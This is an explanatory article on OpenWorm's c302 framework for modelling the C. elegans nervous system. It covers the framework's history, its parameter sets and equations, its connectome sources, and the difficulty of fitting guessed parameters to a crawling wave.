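# c302: OpenWorm's model of the C. elegans nervous system

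## What is c302, and why was it built?

c302 is an open-source software framework, written in Python, that generates computer models of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about one millimetre long. Padraig Gleeson, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, leads its development for OpenWorm, a largely volunteer project that aims to simulate the whole animal. The number in the name is the number of neurons in the adult hermaphrodite. A user chooses some or all of those 302 neurons and a level of biological detail, and c302 writes out a model that standard simulators can run.

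### The worm and its signals

Biologists know the wiring of *C. elegans* unusually well. In 1986, after thirteen years of work, John White of the MRC Laboratory in Cambridge published the first connectome of any animal, a map of which neurons connect to each other and how many connections each pair has. Larson (2026) reports in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* that the map covers 302 neurons and more than 7,000 synapses, all mapped by hand. The neurons drive 95 body-wall muscles, which lie in four rows along the worm. To crawl forwards, the worm alternately contracts the muscles of its back and belly, so that bends travel from head to tail.

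A connectome is a list of the connections between neurons, but the electrical signals that pass along them depend on the cells as much as on the wiring. Every neuron has a voltage across its membrane, the thin wall around the cell. At rest, the inside is some tens of millivolts more negative than the outside. Ion channels, which are protein pores, control this voltage by letting charged atoms through. Potassium flows out through open potassium channels, making the inside more negative, and calcium flows in through open calcium channels, making it more positive. Many channels open and close in response to the voltage, so two neurons with the same connections but different channels can respond differently to the same input.

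Neurons in many animals signal with action potentials, or spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses. In most worm neurons, the voltage instead rises and falls smoothly with the input. One exception is an olfactory neuron called AWA, in which Liu and colleagues (2018) found all-or-nothing action potentials. *DD002* (2026), OpenWorm's design document for c302, includes that paper in its reference list but slightly overstates the case by saying that worm neurons do not fire action potentials.

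Cells signal to each other in two main ways. At a chemical synapse, which works in one direction only, the sending cell releases a transmitter that either excites the receiving cell, raising its voltage, or inhibits it. In the worm, the amount of transmitter released varies continuously with the sending cell's voltage, and modellers call such a synapse graded. A gap junction is a direct electrical connection that carries current either way, from the cell with the higher voltage to the cell with the lower.

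In a muscle, excitation lets calcium into the cell, and the rise in calcium makes the muscle contract. Muscle calcium is therefore the natural place to end a model of the nervous system and begin a model of the body. Calcium is also useful in neurons, because experimenters can film it in living worms with fluorescent markers and modellers can compare their simulated neurons with the recordings.

### OpenWorm and its chain of tools

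OpenWorm began on 1 January 2010, when Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, announced on Twitter a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. According to OpenWorm's history of the project, Idili, Matteo Cantarelli and Stephen Larson founded OpenWorm on a Skype call a year later. They soon began working with Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin in Russia, who had already built their own simulated worm. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) report in *OpenWorm* that more than 90 people in 16 countries had contributed by 2018, with no central source of funding.

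The project had two long-term goals: a simulated worm whose behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from recordings of real worms in the same surroundings, and a faithful model of the underlying biology. The second goal excludes a digital worm that wriggles convincingly but has no neurons. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) argued in *OpenWorm* that such a model would have little scientific value, because biologists could not relate their laboratory measurements to anything in it. Sarma and colleagues chose ion channels as the finest level of detail partly for this reason. Drugs act on channels, and some mutant worms have altered channels, so a model that includes channels could in principle predict how a drug or mutation affects behaviour.

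c302 sits in the middle of a chain of programs. Data come first: a Python library called PyOpenWorm (now owmeta) stores facts about each cell, such as its type and its transmitter, and the connectome supplies the connections. From these c302 builds equations for the voltage of each chosen neuron and muscle, and a simulator solves them. The solution includes the calcium level in every muscle over time. Those calcium values then go to Sibernetic, a 3D physics simulator that Palyanov, Khayrulin and others wrote. It represents the worm's body and the fluid or gel around it as particles, about 100,000 of them in the version that OpenWorm (2026) describes in its roadmap. Sibernetic converts calcium into muscle force and works out how the body moves. In the last step, researchers compare the moving outline with videos of real worms.

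In the 2018 system, information runs through this chain in only one direction, so the neurons move the body but the body's bending has no effect on the neurons. Real worms use this feedback from the body, called proprioception, to help pass a bend from head to tail, so it is a serious omission, particularly for crawling. The developers were already planning a return path in 2018, but the 2026 roadmap still lists it as future work.

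### From neuroConstruct to c302

OpenWorm had a model of the nervous system before it had c302. Its first release, from May to September 2011, started from the Virtual Worm, a three-dimensional anatomical model of the animal. Volunteers converted the shapes of all 302 neurons into compartments, pieces small enough to treat as having a single voltage, and OpenWorm lists the result among that release's features. The volunteers then loaded the cells into neuroConstruct, a graphical program that Gleeson and colleagues had developed earlier for building networks of model neurons. Users could click on a cell, rotate it, generate the complete network and send it to a simulator.

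Each neuron in that model had roughly the right shape and position, but lacked the electrical properties needed to behave like a worm neuron. In the user guide *Running the NeuroML connectome in NeuroConstruct*, OpenWorm's developers warned that the cells' electrical properties were "not yet matched" to those of real worm neurons. Szigeti and colleagues also reported in 2014 that the model had no realistic voltage-dependent channels.

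c302 grew out of this project, and the file paths in the 2026 design document still place its scripts in a folder of the older model's repository. Its approach is close to the opposite, though. The neuroConstruct project was one model with full anatomy. c302 is a set of scripts that write a fresh model each time a user runs them, and in the simplest of those models a neuron is a single point with no branches.

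Modelling neurons at different levels of detail was part of the idea early on. *The OpenWorm Project*, a conference abstract by Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues (2015), listed c302 as one of five tools under development and described it in a single sentence, which mentions neurons ranging from points to many compartments. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) published the full account, *c302*, in a journal issue that followed a Royal Society meeting on modelling the worm.

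That paper has five authors. Gleeson, at University College London, is the framework's lead developer. David Lung, Radu Grosu and Ramin Hasani worked in a group that studies cyber-physical systems at the Technische Universität Wien in Vienna, and Larson represented the OpenWorm Foundation. None of the three Vienna authors is on the 2015 abstract, so they probably joined after the framework was created. The main new result of the 2018 paper is a test of whether a small circuit in c302 could produce the muscle activity of crawling. Lung also wrote a thesis on the crawling simulations that year, which suggests that the Vienna group did most of this part of the work.

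### A family of models

OpenWorm needed to model only one worm, but it built c302 as a program that generates models because nobody knew which model to build. Gleeson and colleagues open their paper by acknowledging that the level of biophysical detail needed to reproduce the worm's behaviour "has yet to be determined".

Szigeti and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a neuron called RIA, in which calcium signals in different parts of the cell encode the movement of the worm's head. A model that treats RIA as one compartment has only one calcium level for the whole cell, so it can't represent these separate signals. A single compartment may be enough for many other neurons. Modeling every cell in full detail isn't a safe default either, because each extra channel or compartment adds quantities that someone has to measure or guess, and increases computing time.

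c302 lets the user choose which part of the nervous system to include and how detailed to make it. The 2018 paper illustrates four options for each, giving sixteen networks that are all based on the same connectome. This puts into practice what Szigeti and colleagues had wanted for OpenWorm as a whole, which was to build a family of worm models and find out how the range of behaviour grows with biological realism. If a model still produces a behaviour after the modeller removes some detail, the model did not need that detail to produce it.

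The plan is sensible, but it depends on having good values for the models' parameters. Simple and detailed models differ in these values as well as in structure. If the values are guesses, a detailed model can fail because a guess was wrong, and its failure is then little evidence about whether the detail matters. The models also differ mainly in how realistically they represent fast electrical signalling. Worm neurons also influence one another through more than 250 neuropeptides and through substances such as dopamine, which spread beyond the synapse. Dopamine helps the worm slow down when it reaches food. None of the levels in the 2018 framework included this kind of signalling, so comparing them could not show whether behaviour depends on it.

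Sarma and colleagues proposed that an integrated model of the worm need not contain more detail than the separate models researchers have already published. This rule seems a reasonable way to keep the work finite, but a model that follows it may still not reproduce the worm's behaviour correctly.

### The case for a shared format

By 2018 researchers had spent decades modelling parts of the worm's biology, including single neurons, the circuit that makes it back away from a tap, and its crawling. Gleeson and colleagues thought these models had taught the field a good deal but were hard to build on, and another stand-alone model would have had the same problem. Each existing model was simplified to suit its own question, and other groups might not be able to reproduce its results if the code was not public.

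OpenWorm wrote c302 to produce its networks in NeuroML, a standard file format for models of neurons and networks. NeuroML stores a model's parameter values separately from its equations. For example, a leaky integrate-and-fire cell is a simple model neuron that sums its input, loses some of it over time, and emits a spike on reaching a threshold. Its NeuroML file contains only values, such as the threshold, reset voltage and capacitance. A companion language called LEMS specifies how to compute the voltage from those values at each time step. Software can read both parts, so a simulator needs no hand-written code for each model. Researchers who disagree about a value can change it without changing the equations.

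All c302 networks run in NEURON, a simulator that the Blue Brain Project and the Allen Institute have also used, and those with single-compartment cells can run in jNeuroML too. Anyone can inspect the networks in a web browser through the Open Source Brain site. Converting two published models of the worm's muscle cells to NeuroML allowed Gleeson and colleagues to include them in c302. Support for graded synapses was added to NeuroML for c302, which made it possible to convert models of other animals that use such synapses, such as a well-known model of a crustacean's stomach rhythm.

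Gleeson was not neutral, as he was first author of the 2010 paper that introduced NeuroML. But the argument is stronger for *C. elegans* than for most animals. Every neuron in the worm has a name, so one laboratory's model of the neuron AVB represents the same cell that another laboratory has recorded, and it makes sense to swap one version for another. A shared format makes a model's errors easier for other people to find, though it cannot make the model correct.

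### The project in 2025 and 2026

c302 is still under active development. Version 0.9.0 appeared in January 2025, and OpenWorm dates version 0.11.0 to 10 December 2025. Two newer versions, 0.11.1 and 0.12.0, have followed on the package page that OpenWorm maintains on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The group is also working on a companion package, the Connectome Toolbox, which collects the various published maps of the worm's wiring. According to OpenWorm, c302 can now build a network from any connectome in it. PyPI (2026) verified version 0.3.5 of the toolbox on 29 September 2026.

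Gleeson did most of this work. In Open Source Brain's record of changes from February 2024 to May 2025, nearly every entry is Gleeson's, and four other contributors made occasional additions. The changes are mostly to software and data: code that reads newer connectomes, automated tests, and simpler installation. An exception is a new type of model cell for use with a two-dimensional worm.

The wider OpenWorm project has few people to carry out its large plans. In February 2026 it published a roadmap from the present model to a simulated worm with all 959 body cells. The roadmap set mid-June 2026 as the target for a complete software package with automatic checks against real worm data, but named no owner for any of the five pieces of work involved. OpenWorm's *Projects Overview* lists the program for comparing simulated and real movement as "Revival needed". In OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked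 Questions*, the team says it has "not enough hands" for everything it wants to do. White, who mapped the connectome forty years ago, gave the foundation his share of the 2026 Wiley Prize in Biomedical Sciences, the largest single gift it has received. According to Larson's announcement, the money is earmarked for a 3D anatomy browser and student travel, so it will not directly fund work on c302.

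On the repository's front page, *The c302 modelling framework for C. elegans*, OpenWorm's developers caution that not every configuration gives physiologically realistic results. In 2018, Sarma and colleagues called the detail in the whole simulation "inadequate for biological research", chiefly because it lacked realistic ion channels for the worm's different cells. OpenWorm has since converted published models of two individual neurons to NeuroML, but all 302 neurons are still identical in the working simulation that the 2026 roadmap describes.

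## How does c302 turn a wiring diagram into a running model?

A c302 user chooses which cells to include and which parameter set to use. A parameter set is a file that specifies the kind of model neuron, the kind of synapse and the numbers that go with them. c302 then looks up the connections between the chosen cells in a published connectome and writes out the network as equations with the numbers filled in. The equations also need to include how much current each connection carries, which the connectome does not record.

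### Choosing the cells

The smallest networks have two cells. The repository's front page has a one-line command for a network of AVBR, an interneuron that is active when the worm crawls forwards, and VD3, a motor neuron. The command injects 2.9 picoamperes of current into AVBR and simulates 300 milliseconds. The largest network has all 302 neurons and 96 muscles, one more muscle than the worm has, because Gleeson and colleagues gave each of the four rows 24 muscles for convenience. Ready-made scripts cover circuits of intermediate size, such as the one that makes the worm back away from a tap.

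c302 includes a connection only if both of its cells are in the network, as Lung (2018) explains in the thesis on the crawling simulations. A partial network therefore gets no input from the neurons left out. Even in the full network, sensory neurons get no sensory input, because c302 does not model how touch or smell changes a cell's voltage. The user makes up for both gaps by injecting current into chosen cells, and the choice of where, when and how much to inject is already a hypothesis about how the circuit works.

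### One command, from script to voltage traces

The pharynx is the muscular tube that pumps bacteria into the worm's gut. Its 20 neurons have few connections to the rest of the nervous system, so it is a reasonable part to model alone. To build this network with parameter set B, the user types:

`python c302/c302_Pharyngeal.py B`

The script contains the list of 20 cells. It loads the numbers from a file called parameters_B.py, and c302 reads the connections among the 20 cells from the connectome. c302 then writes two files. One is the NeuroML description of the network, which lists the cells, their positions in the body, the weight of every connection and any injected currents. The other is a LEMS file with instructions for the simulation: how long it should last, how small the time steps should be and what to plot. A second command runs it:

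`pynml examples/LEMS_c302_B_Pharyngeal.xml`

This starts the simulator jNeuroML. At each time step, jNeuroML adds up the currents flowing into each cell, works out how much they change the cell's voltage, and uses the new voltages to calculate the next currents. At the end, it plots 20 voltage traces and 20 traces of activity, a quantity that set B adds.

Typing D instead of B produces a model of the same 20 cells with the same connection counts, but includes each cell's branches. jNeuroML cannot run branched cells, so the user converts the files into code for NEURON and compiles it before running the model. The results include each cell's calcium as well as its voltage.

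### Where the connections come from

In 2018, c302 users could switch between two connectomes by changing one setting. The older connectome was a set of spreadsheets that Lav Varshney and colleagues had published in 2011. The newer one came from the WormWiring project in Scott Emmons's laboratory at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. It was more complete, but Gleeson and colleagues thought the older data might suit many studies better because the newer data was still unpublished. Emmons's group published its maps in 2019, with Steven Cook as first author.

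OpenWorm's *DD020* (2026), a policy document on connectome data, makes the 2019 map the default for the adult hermaphrodite, partly because it corrects about 150 errors in White's original. For cross-checks, it recommends the adult map by Daniel Witvliet and colleagues (2021), who mapped eight worms at ages from newly hatched to adult. Under the policy, models should obtain both maps through the Connectome Toolbox, which offers more than 30 datasets in one format with consistent cell names. *DD020* lists the main simulation's neural model as still using an older spreadsheet reader in February 2026, although Gleeson and colleagues had a test version of c302 for the toolbox in December 2024.

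Swapping connectomes is useful because connection counts differ between maps, which laboratories have made from different animals using different methods. If a simulated behaviour appears with one map but not another, it may depend on a peculiarity of one worm or an error in tracing its neurons.

Two default rules turn the connectome into synapses. The first sets each synapse's weight by multiplying a baseline conductance by the number of connections counted. Conductance is a measure of how easily current passes, given here in nanosiemens (nS). In the pharynx network that Gleeson and colleagues illustrate, the baseline for chemical synapses is 0.01 nS, so a pair of neurons with 13 connections gets 0.13 nS. Under this rule, all connections of the same class are equally strong.

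The second rule sets the polarity of each chemical synapse, making it inhibitory if the sending cell's transmitter is GABA and excitatory otherwise. Gleeson and colleagues call this a first approximation. A transmitter's effect also depends on the receptor it binds to, so the transmitter alone does not always determine polarity. Users can override both rules. Lung extended c302 so that a single line can change a whole group of synapses, for example by making all synapses from the DB motor neurons to the DD motor neurons inhibitory.

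### What each parameter set can represent

The main sets differ in their model neurons and in how signals cross between them.

| Set | Model neuron | Chemical synapses | Gap junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Integrate-and-fire | Spike-triggered | Treated as spike-triggered synapses |
| B | Integrate-and-fire, plus an activity value | Spike-triggered | Electrical |
| C | One compartment with ion channels | Spike-triggered | Electrical |
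| C1 | As in C | Graded | Electrical |
| D | Many compartments with ion channels | Spike-triggered | Electrical |
| D1 | As in D | Graded | Electrical |

A spike-triggered synapse acts only when the sending cell's voltage crosses a threshold. In the simplest version defined in NeuroML's *Synapses*, the conductance in the receiving cell then jumps by the weight and decays exponentially until the next spike. Set A uses spike-triggered transmission for every connection, so a neuron that stays below its threshold has no effect on any other cell. The set is useful for checking which neurons a signal could reach through the wiring, but it cannot show a small voltage change spreading from one neuron to the next. OpenWorm recommends it in the 2026 design document only for testing the layout of a network.

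Set B models gap junctions as electrical connections, so small voltage differences can pass between cells without a spike. It also gives each neuron an activity value between 0 and 1 that averages its recent firing. Chemical synapses still transmit only when a neuron spikes. Neither set A nor set B contains ion channels, so neither can predict the effect of an ion channel mutation.

Set C adds the channels. Each neuron has a leak channel that is always open, a fast potassium channel, a slow potassium channel and a calcium channel. The developers took all four from a model of the worm's muscle. Because calcium has its own channel, the model can also calculate each cell's calcium level. Every neuron has the same channels in the same amounts, so a sensory neuron and a motor neuron still differ only in their connections and the current they receive.

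Set D spreads the channels over each cell's branching shape, taken from the Virtual Worm reconstructions, so voltage and calcium can differ between branches. Reproducing a local signal correctly, though, requires the position of each synapse along its branch. Witvliet and colleagues' reconstructions include those positions, but OpenWorm notes that the toolbox's readers for their data currently provide only connections between whole neurons. OpenWorm has also ruled out using branched cells for all 302 neurons as standard, partly because the simulations would take too long.

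### Graded synapses and spiking neurons

C1 and D1 replace spike-triggered chemical synapses with graded ones, and OpenWorm's 2026 design document makes C1 the default. There is good biological support for graded synapses. Spikes in most animals depend on sodium channels that open in response to voltage, and Lung points out that *C. elegans* lacks them. Worm neurons rely mostly on calcium to raise their voltage instead. Experiments on the synapses between neurons and muscles have also found that transmitter release varies continuously with the voltage.

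The olfactory neuron AWA does fire action potentials, but graded synapses can still transmit them because their output follows the sender's voltage, whatever its shape. C1 lacks a separate model of AWA with the channels needed to produce spikes. OpenWorm plans to move neurons that turn out to need spikes up to level D, but the extra compartments would not be enough without changes to the channels.

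C1 neurons can still spike despite their graded synapses, because changing the synapse leaves the cell as it was. Lung injected pulses of 1 to 6 picoamperes into a C1 neuron and found that it fired in heavy bursts at 4 picoamperes and above. Lung adjusted the channels' properties, mainly their conductances and reversal potentials, to produce another parameter set, C2, whose neurons respond smoothly to the same pulses. The 2026 design document tells users to expect smooth traces from C1, which is hard to reconcile with Lung's result.

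### The equations

In the sets with ion channels, the voltage of a single-compartment neuron follows from the currents flowing into it:

`C × dV/dt = I_channels + I_syn + I_gap + I_ext`

V is the voltage across the membrane and t is time, so dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes. C is the capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change the voltage by one unit. I_channels is the sum of the currents through the cell's four types of ion channel. I_syn is the current from chemical synapses, I_gap is the current from gap junctions, and I_ext is any current the user injects. A positive current raises the voltage.

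Each channel's current has the same form:

`I = x × g × (E − V)`

Here g is the conductance when all channels of that type are open, and x is the fraction of them open at a given moment, between 0 and 1. E is the reversal potential, the voltage at which the current through the channel changes direction. In the 2026 design document, E is −60 millivolts (mV) for potassium, +40 mV for calcium and −50 mV for the leak, whose x is always 1. For the other channels, x depends on one or more gates. Each gate moves towards a target that varies with voltage along an S-shaped curve, and takes a characteristic time to get there.

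Calcium has an equation of its own:

`d[Ca]/dt = ρ × I_Ca / A − ([Ca] − [Ca]_rest) / τ_Ca`

[Ca] is the calcium concentration inside the cell, I_Ca is the current through the calcium channels, A is the cell's surface area, and ρ is a factor that converts incoming current into a change in concentration. The second term brings calcium back towards its resting level, [Ca]_rest, over a time set by τ_Ca. In Lung's version calcium also acts on the voltage, because the calcium channel closes as calcium builds up inside the cell. The same equations describe the muscles, with different parameter values.

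A graded synapse needs a variable s for how active it is, from 0 (silent) to 1 (fully active). NeuroML defines it as follows:

`I_syn = w × g_syn × s × (E_syn − V)`

`ds/dt = (s_target − s) / τ_s`

`s_target = 1 / (1 + exp((V_th − V_pre) / δ))`

`τ_s = (1 − s_target) / k`

In the first line, w is the number of connections, g_syn is the baseline conductance and V is the voltage of the receiving cell. The synapse is excitatory if its reversal potential, E_syn, is well above the receiving cell's usual voltage and inhibitory if it is below. V_pre is the sending cell's voltage, and V_th is the value of V_pre at which the synapse is half active. The slope δ determines how sharply activity rises around that point. τ_s is the time s takes to approach its target, and k is the rate at which transmitter comes off the receptor.

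The choice of V_th has a large effect, but the connectome provides no basis for choosing it. The design document sets V_th to 0 mV and δ to 5 mV. With these values, a sending neuron activates the synapse by less than 0.01% at −50 mV, about 2% at −20 mV, 12% at −10 mV and 50% at 0 mV. A neuron near rest therefore transmits almost as little as it would through a spike-triggered synapse. One of NeuroML's examples sets V_th to −35 mV, and a neuron at −20 mV would then activate the synapse by about 95%.

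The gap junction has the simplest equation:

`I_gap = w × g_gap × (V_neighbour − V)`

V_neighbour is the voltage of the cell on the other side, w is again the number of connections, and g_gap is the conductance of one connection. The two voltages alone set the direction of the current, so c302 needs no polarity rule for gap junctions.

### A worked example

A single neuron with one gap junction shows how the assumed conductances shape the result. In the design document, each neuron is a sphere 5 micrometres across, with a surface area of about 78.5 square micrometres. OpenWorm's front page gives the leak conductance in parameters_C.py as 0.005 millisiemens per square centimetre (mS/cm²). Multiplying the two gives a leak conductance of about 0.004 nS for the whole cell. One gap junction connection has a conductance of 0.01 nS, about two and a half times the leak.

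Suppose that the other channels are shut and that the neighbour's voltage stays 20 mV above the cell's resting level. Current enters through the gap junction and the cell's voltage rises. As it rises, less current enters and more escapes through the leak, until the two are equal:

`rise = 20 mV × g_gap / (g_gap + g_leak) = 20 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0039) ≈ 14 mV`

OpenWorm suggests trying a leak of 0.02 mS/cm² instead to see how the model's behaviour changes. That fourfold increase stops the neuron from spiking in the full set C model and roughly halves the effect of a single connection in this simpler calculation.

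| Connections in the gap junction | Rise with a leak of 0.005 mS/cm² | Rise with a leak of 0.02 mS/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 mV | 7.8 mV |
| 4 | 18.2 mV | 14.4 mV |
| 15 | 19.5 mV | 18.1 mV |

Real connection counts span this range. In the WormWiring data that Lung used, the gap junction between AVBR and the motor neuron DB1 has 15 connections, while the one between DB3 and DB4 has a single connection. With the lower leak, this fifteenfold difference changes the rise by only 5 mV, because one connection is already enough to bring the cell's voltage most of the way to its neighbour's. With the higher leak, the same difference changes the rise by about 10 mV. Four connections with the higher leak give exactly the same rise as one connection with the lower, so a modeller could not tell from the final voltage alone which network produced it.

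The other channels are partly open too, and the slow potassium channel has a large effect. Its maximum conductance in the design document is 3 mS/cm², 600 times the lower leak value. If it follows the opening curve that Lung lists for C2, about 1% of these channels are open at −50 mV, which gives a conductance about seven times that of the leak. Adding the channel to the calculation lowers the cell's resting voltage to about −58 mV. A neighbour 20 mV above that level, connected by the same single gap junction, then raises the cell's voltage by about 5 mV instead of 14 mV.

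## Which numbers does the wiring diagram leave c302 to guess?

c302's equations need many numbers besides the connection counts, including the conductances, the voltages at which channels open and the time a synapse takes to respond. The developers took some of them from worm muscle and some from other animals, and guessed the rest.

### Muscle channels in every neuron

Worm neurons are only a few micrometres across and hard to record from with an electrode, so the developers had few measurements of neuronal currents when they wrote c302's model neuron. Muscle was better understood. Jospin and colleagues had measured the potassium and calcium currents of body-wall muscle in 2002, and Boyle and Cohen based a muscle model on those measurements in 2008. The developers put Boyle and Cohen's channels into all 302 neurons. OpenWorm's 2026 design document for c302 lists this as a known approximation.

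Giving every neuron the same channels means c302 needs only four channel conductances, rather than the 1,208 it would need if each cell had its own values. But real neurons differ in their channels. In 2019 Nicoletti and colleagues published models of two worm neurons, the smell neuron AWC and the head motor neuron RMD. According to OpenWorm's *DD005 Draft GitHub Issues*, a list of proposed programming tasks, the AWC model has 16 kinds of channel and the RMD model has 15, and the two sets differ.

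The developers record a name, value, source and certainty score for each entry in a parameter file. The repository's front page shows three entries from set C with the source "BlindGuess" and a certainty of 0.1: the leak conductance of neurons, the leak conductance of muscles, and the leak's reversal potential. Whether a set C neuron spikes at all depends on the first of these guesses, since quadrupling the neuronal leak conductance stops the spiking.

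### Smoother neurons, at a price

Before building the crawling circuit, Lung ran into this problem with C1 neurons, which fired in bursts at 4 picoamperes (pA) and above. Lung smoothed their response by hand, changing one value a little at a time and checking the simulated voltage after each change. The resulting set, C2, differs considerably from the values that the 2026 design document gives for C1:

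| Quantity | C1, 2026 design document | C2, Lung's thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane capacitance | 1 µF/cm² | 5 µF/cm² |
| Leak conductance | 0.005 mS/cm² | 0.002 mS/cm² |
| Slow potassium conductance | 3 mS/cm² | 0.46 mS/cm² |
| Fast potassium conductance | 0.071 mS/cm² | 0.043 mS/cm² |
| Calcium conductance | 3 mS/cm² | 1.8 mS/cm² |
| Calcium reversal potential | +40 mV | +10 mV |

Lung thought C2's voltages were probably more realistic than C1's, but called C2's parameters "most likely unrealistic". For example, C2's capacitance is five times the value of about 1 µF/cm² that biologists usually measure in cell membranes. A larger capacitance slows every change in voltage, so it can smooth out bursts even if the channels are wrong.

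Also, in C2 the calcium level inside the neuron falls as the injected current rises, a fault that Lung noticed but did not fix. The lower reversal potential can explain this, because the calcium current falls to zero as the voltage approaches +10 mV. With Lung's values, a steady input of 2 pA holds the neuron a few millivolts above zero, where the calcium current is near its maximum. An input of 6 pA holds it between 7 and 8 mV, where about half as much calcium enters.

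A researcher who compared C2 with calcium recordings from living worms could therefore mistake a strongly driven model neuron for a weakly active one.

### The strength, sign and speed of synapses

Scaling each weight by the connection count is a reasonable start, because a pair of neurons with twenty connections probably interacts more strongly than a pair with one. But the count doesn't capture differences in the connections' size, how much transmitter they release or how many receptors receive it. The connectome also doesn't supply the baseline conductance. It was 0.01 nS in Gleeson and colleagues' pharynx network, while the 2026 design document gives 0.09 nS for every chemical synapse and lists uniform weights as another known approximation.

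The default rule for polarity has better evidence, because biologists know which transmitter most worm neurons release. But it doesn't always hold. Chalasani and colleagues found in 2007 that the neuron AWC releases glutamate onto two interneurons, exciting AIB but inhibiting AIY, because the two have different glutamate receptors. c302's rule gets the AIY synapse wrong because it treats only GABA as inhibitory.

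Gleeson and colleagues based one of c302's two graded synapse models on an earlier model of worm crawling and the other on the crustacean stomach model of Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004). In the crustacean-based model, the design document's rate for transmitter leaving the receptor, 0.025 per millisecond, is the one Prinz and colleagues used for fast glutamate synapses. In the NeuroML equations, this rate gives a silent synapse a time constant of 40 milliseconds and a half-active one 20 milliseconds. A worm synapse could be much faster or slower, which would change how quickly a bend could travel through the circuit.

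### Fitting the synapses to a wave

Modellers can also choose the output they want and search for numbers that produce it. OpenWorm's developers had already made the simulated body crawl and swim by driving its muscles with simple sine waves. In the abstract *Biological Neurons Are Different From Neural Networks*, they describe using machine learning to find c302 parameters that would make the neurons produce the same waves.

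Lung's thesis reports a series of such searches. The network contained the two AVB interneurons, the seven DB motor neurons, and the muscles along the worm's back that the DB neurons excite. Lung injected 15 pA into AVB for 850 milliseconds and wanted the DB neurons to fire one after another from front to back, 10 milliseconds apart. Lung searched with a genetic algorithm, a program that tries many sets of values, keeps those that come closest to the target, and combines and alters them to make new ones. Each set it tries requires one simulation, called an evaluation.

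An ordinary gap junction would not easily produce the delays, because AVB connects to all seven neurons and would start raising their voltages together. Lung therefore used a non-standard "delayed" gap junction between AVB and the DB neurons:

`I_gap = g × s × (V_AVB − V_DB)`

`s = 1 / (1 + exp(σ × (μ − V_AVB)))`

Here g is the maximum conductance, μ is the AVB voltage at which the junction is half open, and σ determines how sharply it opens. As AVB's voltage rises, a junction with a low μ opens before one with a high μ, so different values of μ can make the DB neurons fire at different times even though the equation contains no delay. Lung introduced this junction to produce a travelling wave and called it uncommon.

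The first search adjusted all the synapses and stopped after 2,000 evaluations. The second adjusted only the connections from AVB to the DB neurons and among the DB neurons, and ran for 4,000 evaluations. The table gives the time of each neuron's first spike, rounded to the nearest millisecond.

| Neuron | Target (ms) | All synapses adjusted (ms) | Only connections between neurons adjusted (ms) |
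|---|---|---|---|
| DB1 | 115 | 139 | 116 |
| DB2 | 125 | 143 | 131 |
| DB3 | 135 | 144 | 135 |
| DB4 | 145 | 147 | 153 |
| DB5 | 155 | 146 | 155 |
| DB6 | 165 | 147 | 170 |
| DB7 | 175 | 145 | 167 |

In the first search, all seven neurons fired within 9 milliseconds of each other, and the muscles contracted almost together. Lung thought the algorithm had probably got stuck in a local minimum, a solution that small changes can't improve, even though better ones exist. The second search came within 9 milliseconds of every target, but DB7 fired before DB6. Lung had also doubled the number of evaluations and widened the permitted range of μ, so the improvement may not have come only from using fewer parameters.

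Even a perfect result would not have matched a real worm's timing. Lung gives typical crawling figures of one bend cycle every two seconds and a wavelength of 0.8 millimetres. A bend therefore travels at about 0.4 millimetres per second and takes more than a second to cover half the worm's length. Lung's targets allowed 60 milliseconds for the whole chain of DB neurons, so the search tested only whether the circuit could fire in order.

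A third search kept the connections between neurons fixed and adjusted the synapses from DB1 and DB2 to the muscles, aiming for 4 muscle spikes per second. All seven target muscles spiked 3.96 to 4.10 times per second, but their timing became irregular after the first spike. Lung then went back to the second search's values and tuned the muscle synapses by hand. One early version produced a good wave, but no other complete wave followed in a longer simulation, because the motor neurons had not yet settled into a steady rhythm when the first one occurred. Lung next worked on aligning the later spikes, adjusting only the upper-left muscles and leaving the upper-right ones as a control. After dozens of trials the spikes lined up well, though not at even intervals. In a final series of longer simulations, muscles near the tail still received less excitation than those near the head and spiked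 at a different rate.

### Why a good fit does not settle the numbers

Lung's first search could not determine the strength of the synapses from DB neurons to muscles. The algorithm could set it anywhere between 0.02 and 2 nS, but its only targets were the neurons' firing times. Because these synapses carry signals only from neuron to muscle, their strength had no effect on the neurons, and any value in that range would have given the same score.

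Parameters that do affect the output can be just as hard to determine, because a change in one can cancel a change in another. Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the crustacean circuit, each with a different combination of channel conductances and synaptic strengths. Very different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. Finding values that make c302 produce a crawling wave is therefore only weak evidence that a worm has those values. Lung said that C2's parameters, too, can only be guessed without recordings from each kind of neuron, because different sets can give the same output.

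Experiments that disturb the circuit can help to separate the candidates in a way that fitting normal behaviour more closely cannot. Two models with the same normal rhythm may behave differently once an experimenter removes a channel or silences a neuron, and a modeller can discard the one that doesn't match the experimental result.

In *From the connectome to brain function*, Bargmann and Marder (2013) argued more broadly that a connectome is necessary but only limits what a circuit could do, without determining what it does. Bargmann studied the worm and Marder the crustacean stomach, two systems whose wiring biologists had known for years without being able to explain all of their behaviour. One reason is that neurons differ in their channels. Another is that substances such as neuropeptides can change the strength of synapses and the properties of cells, so one wiring diagram can support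 several working circuits. Many circuits also have parallel routes between the same neurons, and the diagram does not show which route matters at a given moment.

c302 is open to this criticism, but its design is also a sensible response. A modeller has to use some value for every conductance, and c302's developers put theirs in files where anyone can read them, see that a source is "BlindGuess", and substitute something better. Many published models bury such choices in code.

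However, replacing a guess is harder than editing one line, because modellers tune the other values around it. Lung adjusted the synapses to suit C2 neurons, so a more accurate neuron could easily make the wave worse until someone retuned them. OpenWorm's design document warns contributors about this and tells them to retest the whole network after improving a cell, predict the result from biology before running the simulation, and replace tuning by hand with a logged, systematic search.

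### Signals without wires

The connectome has no entry for neuropeptides or substances such as dopamine. Leaving them out amounts to setting the strength of every such signal to zero.

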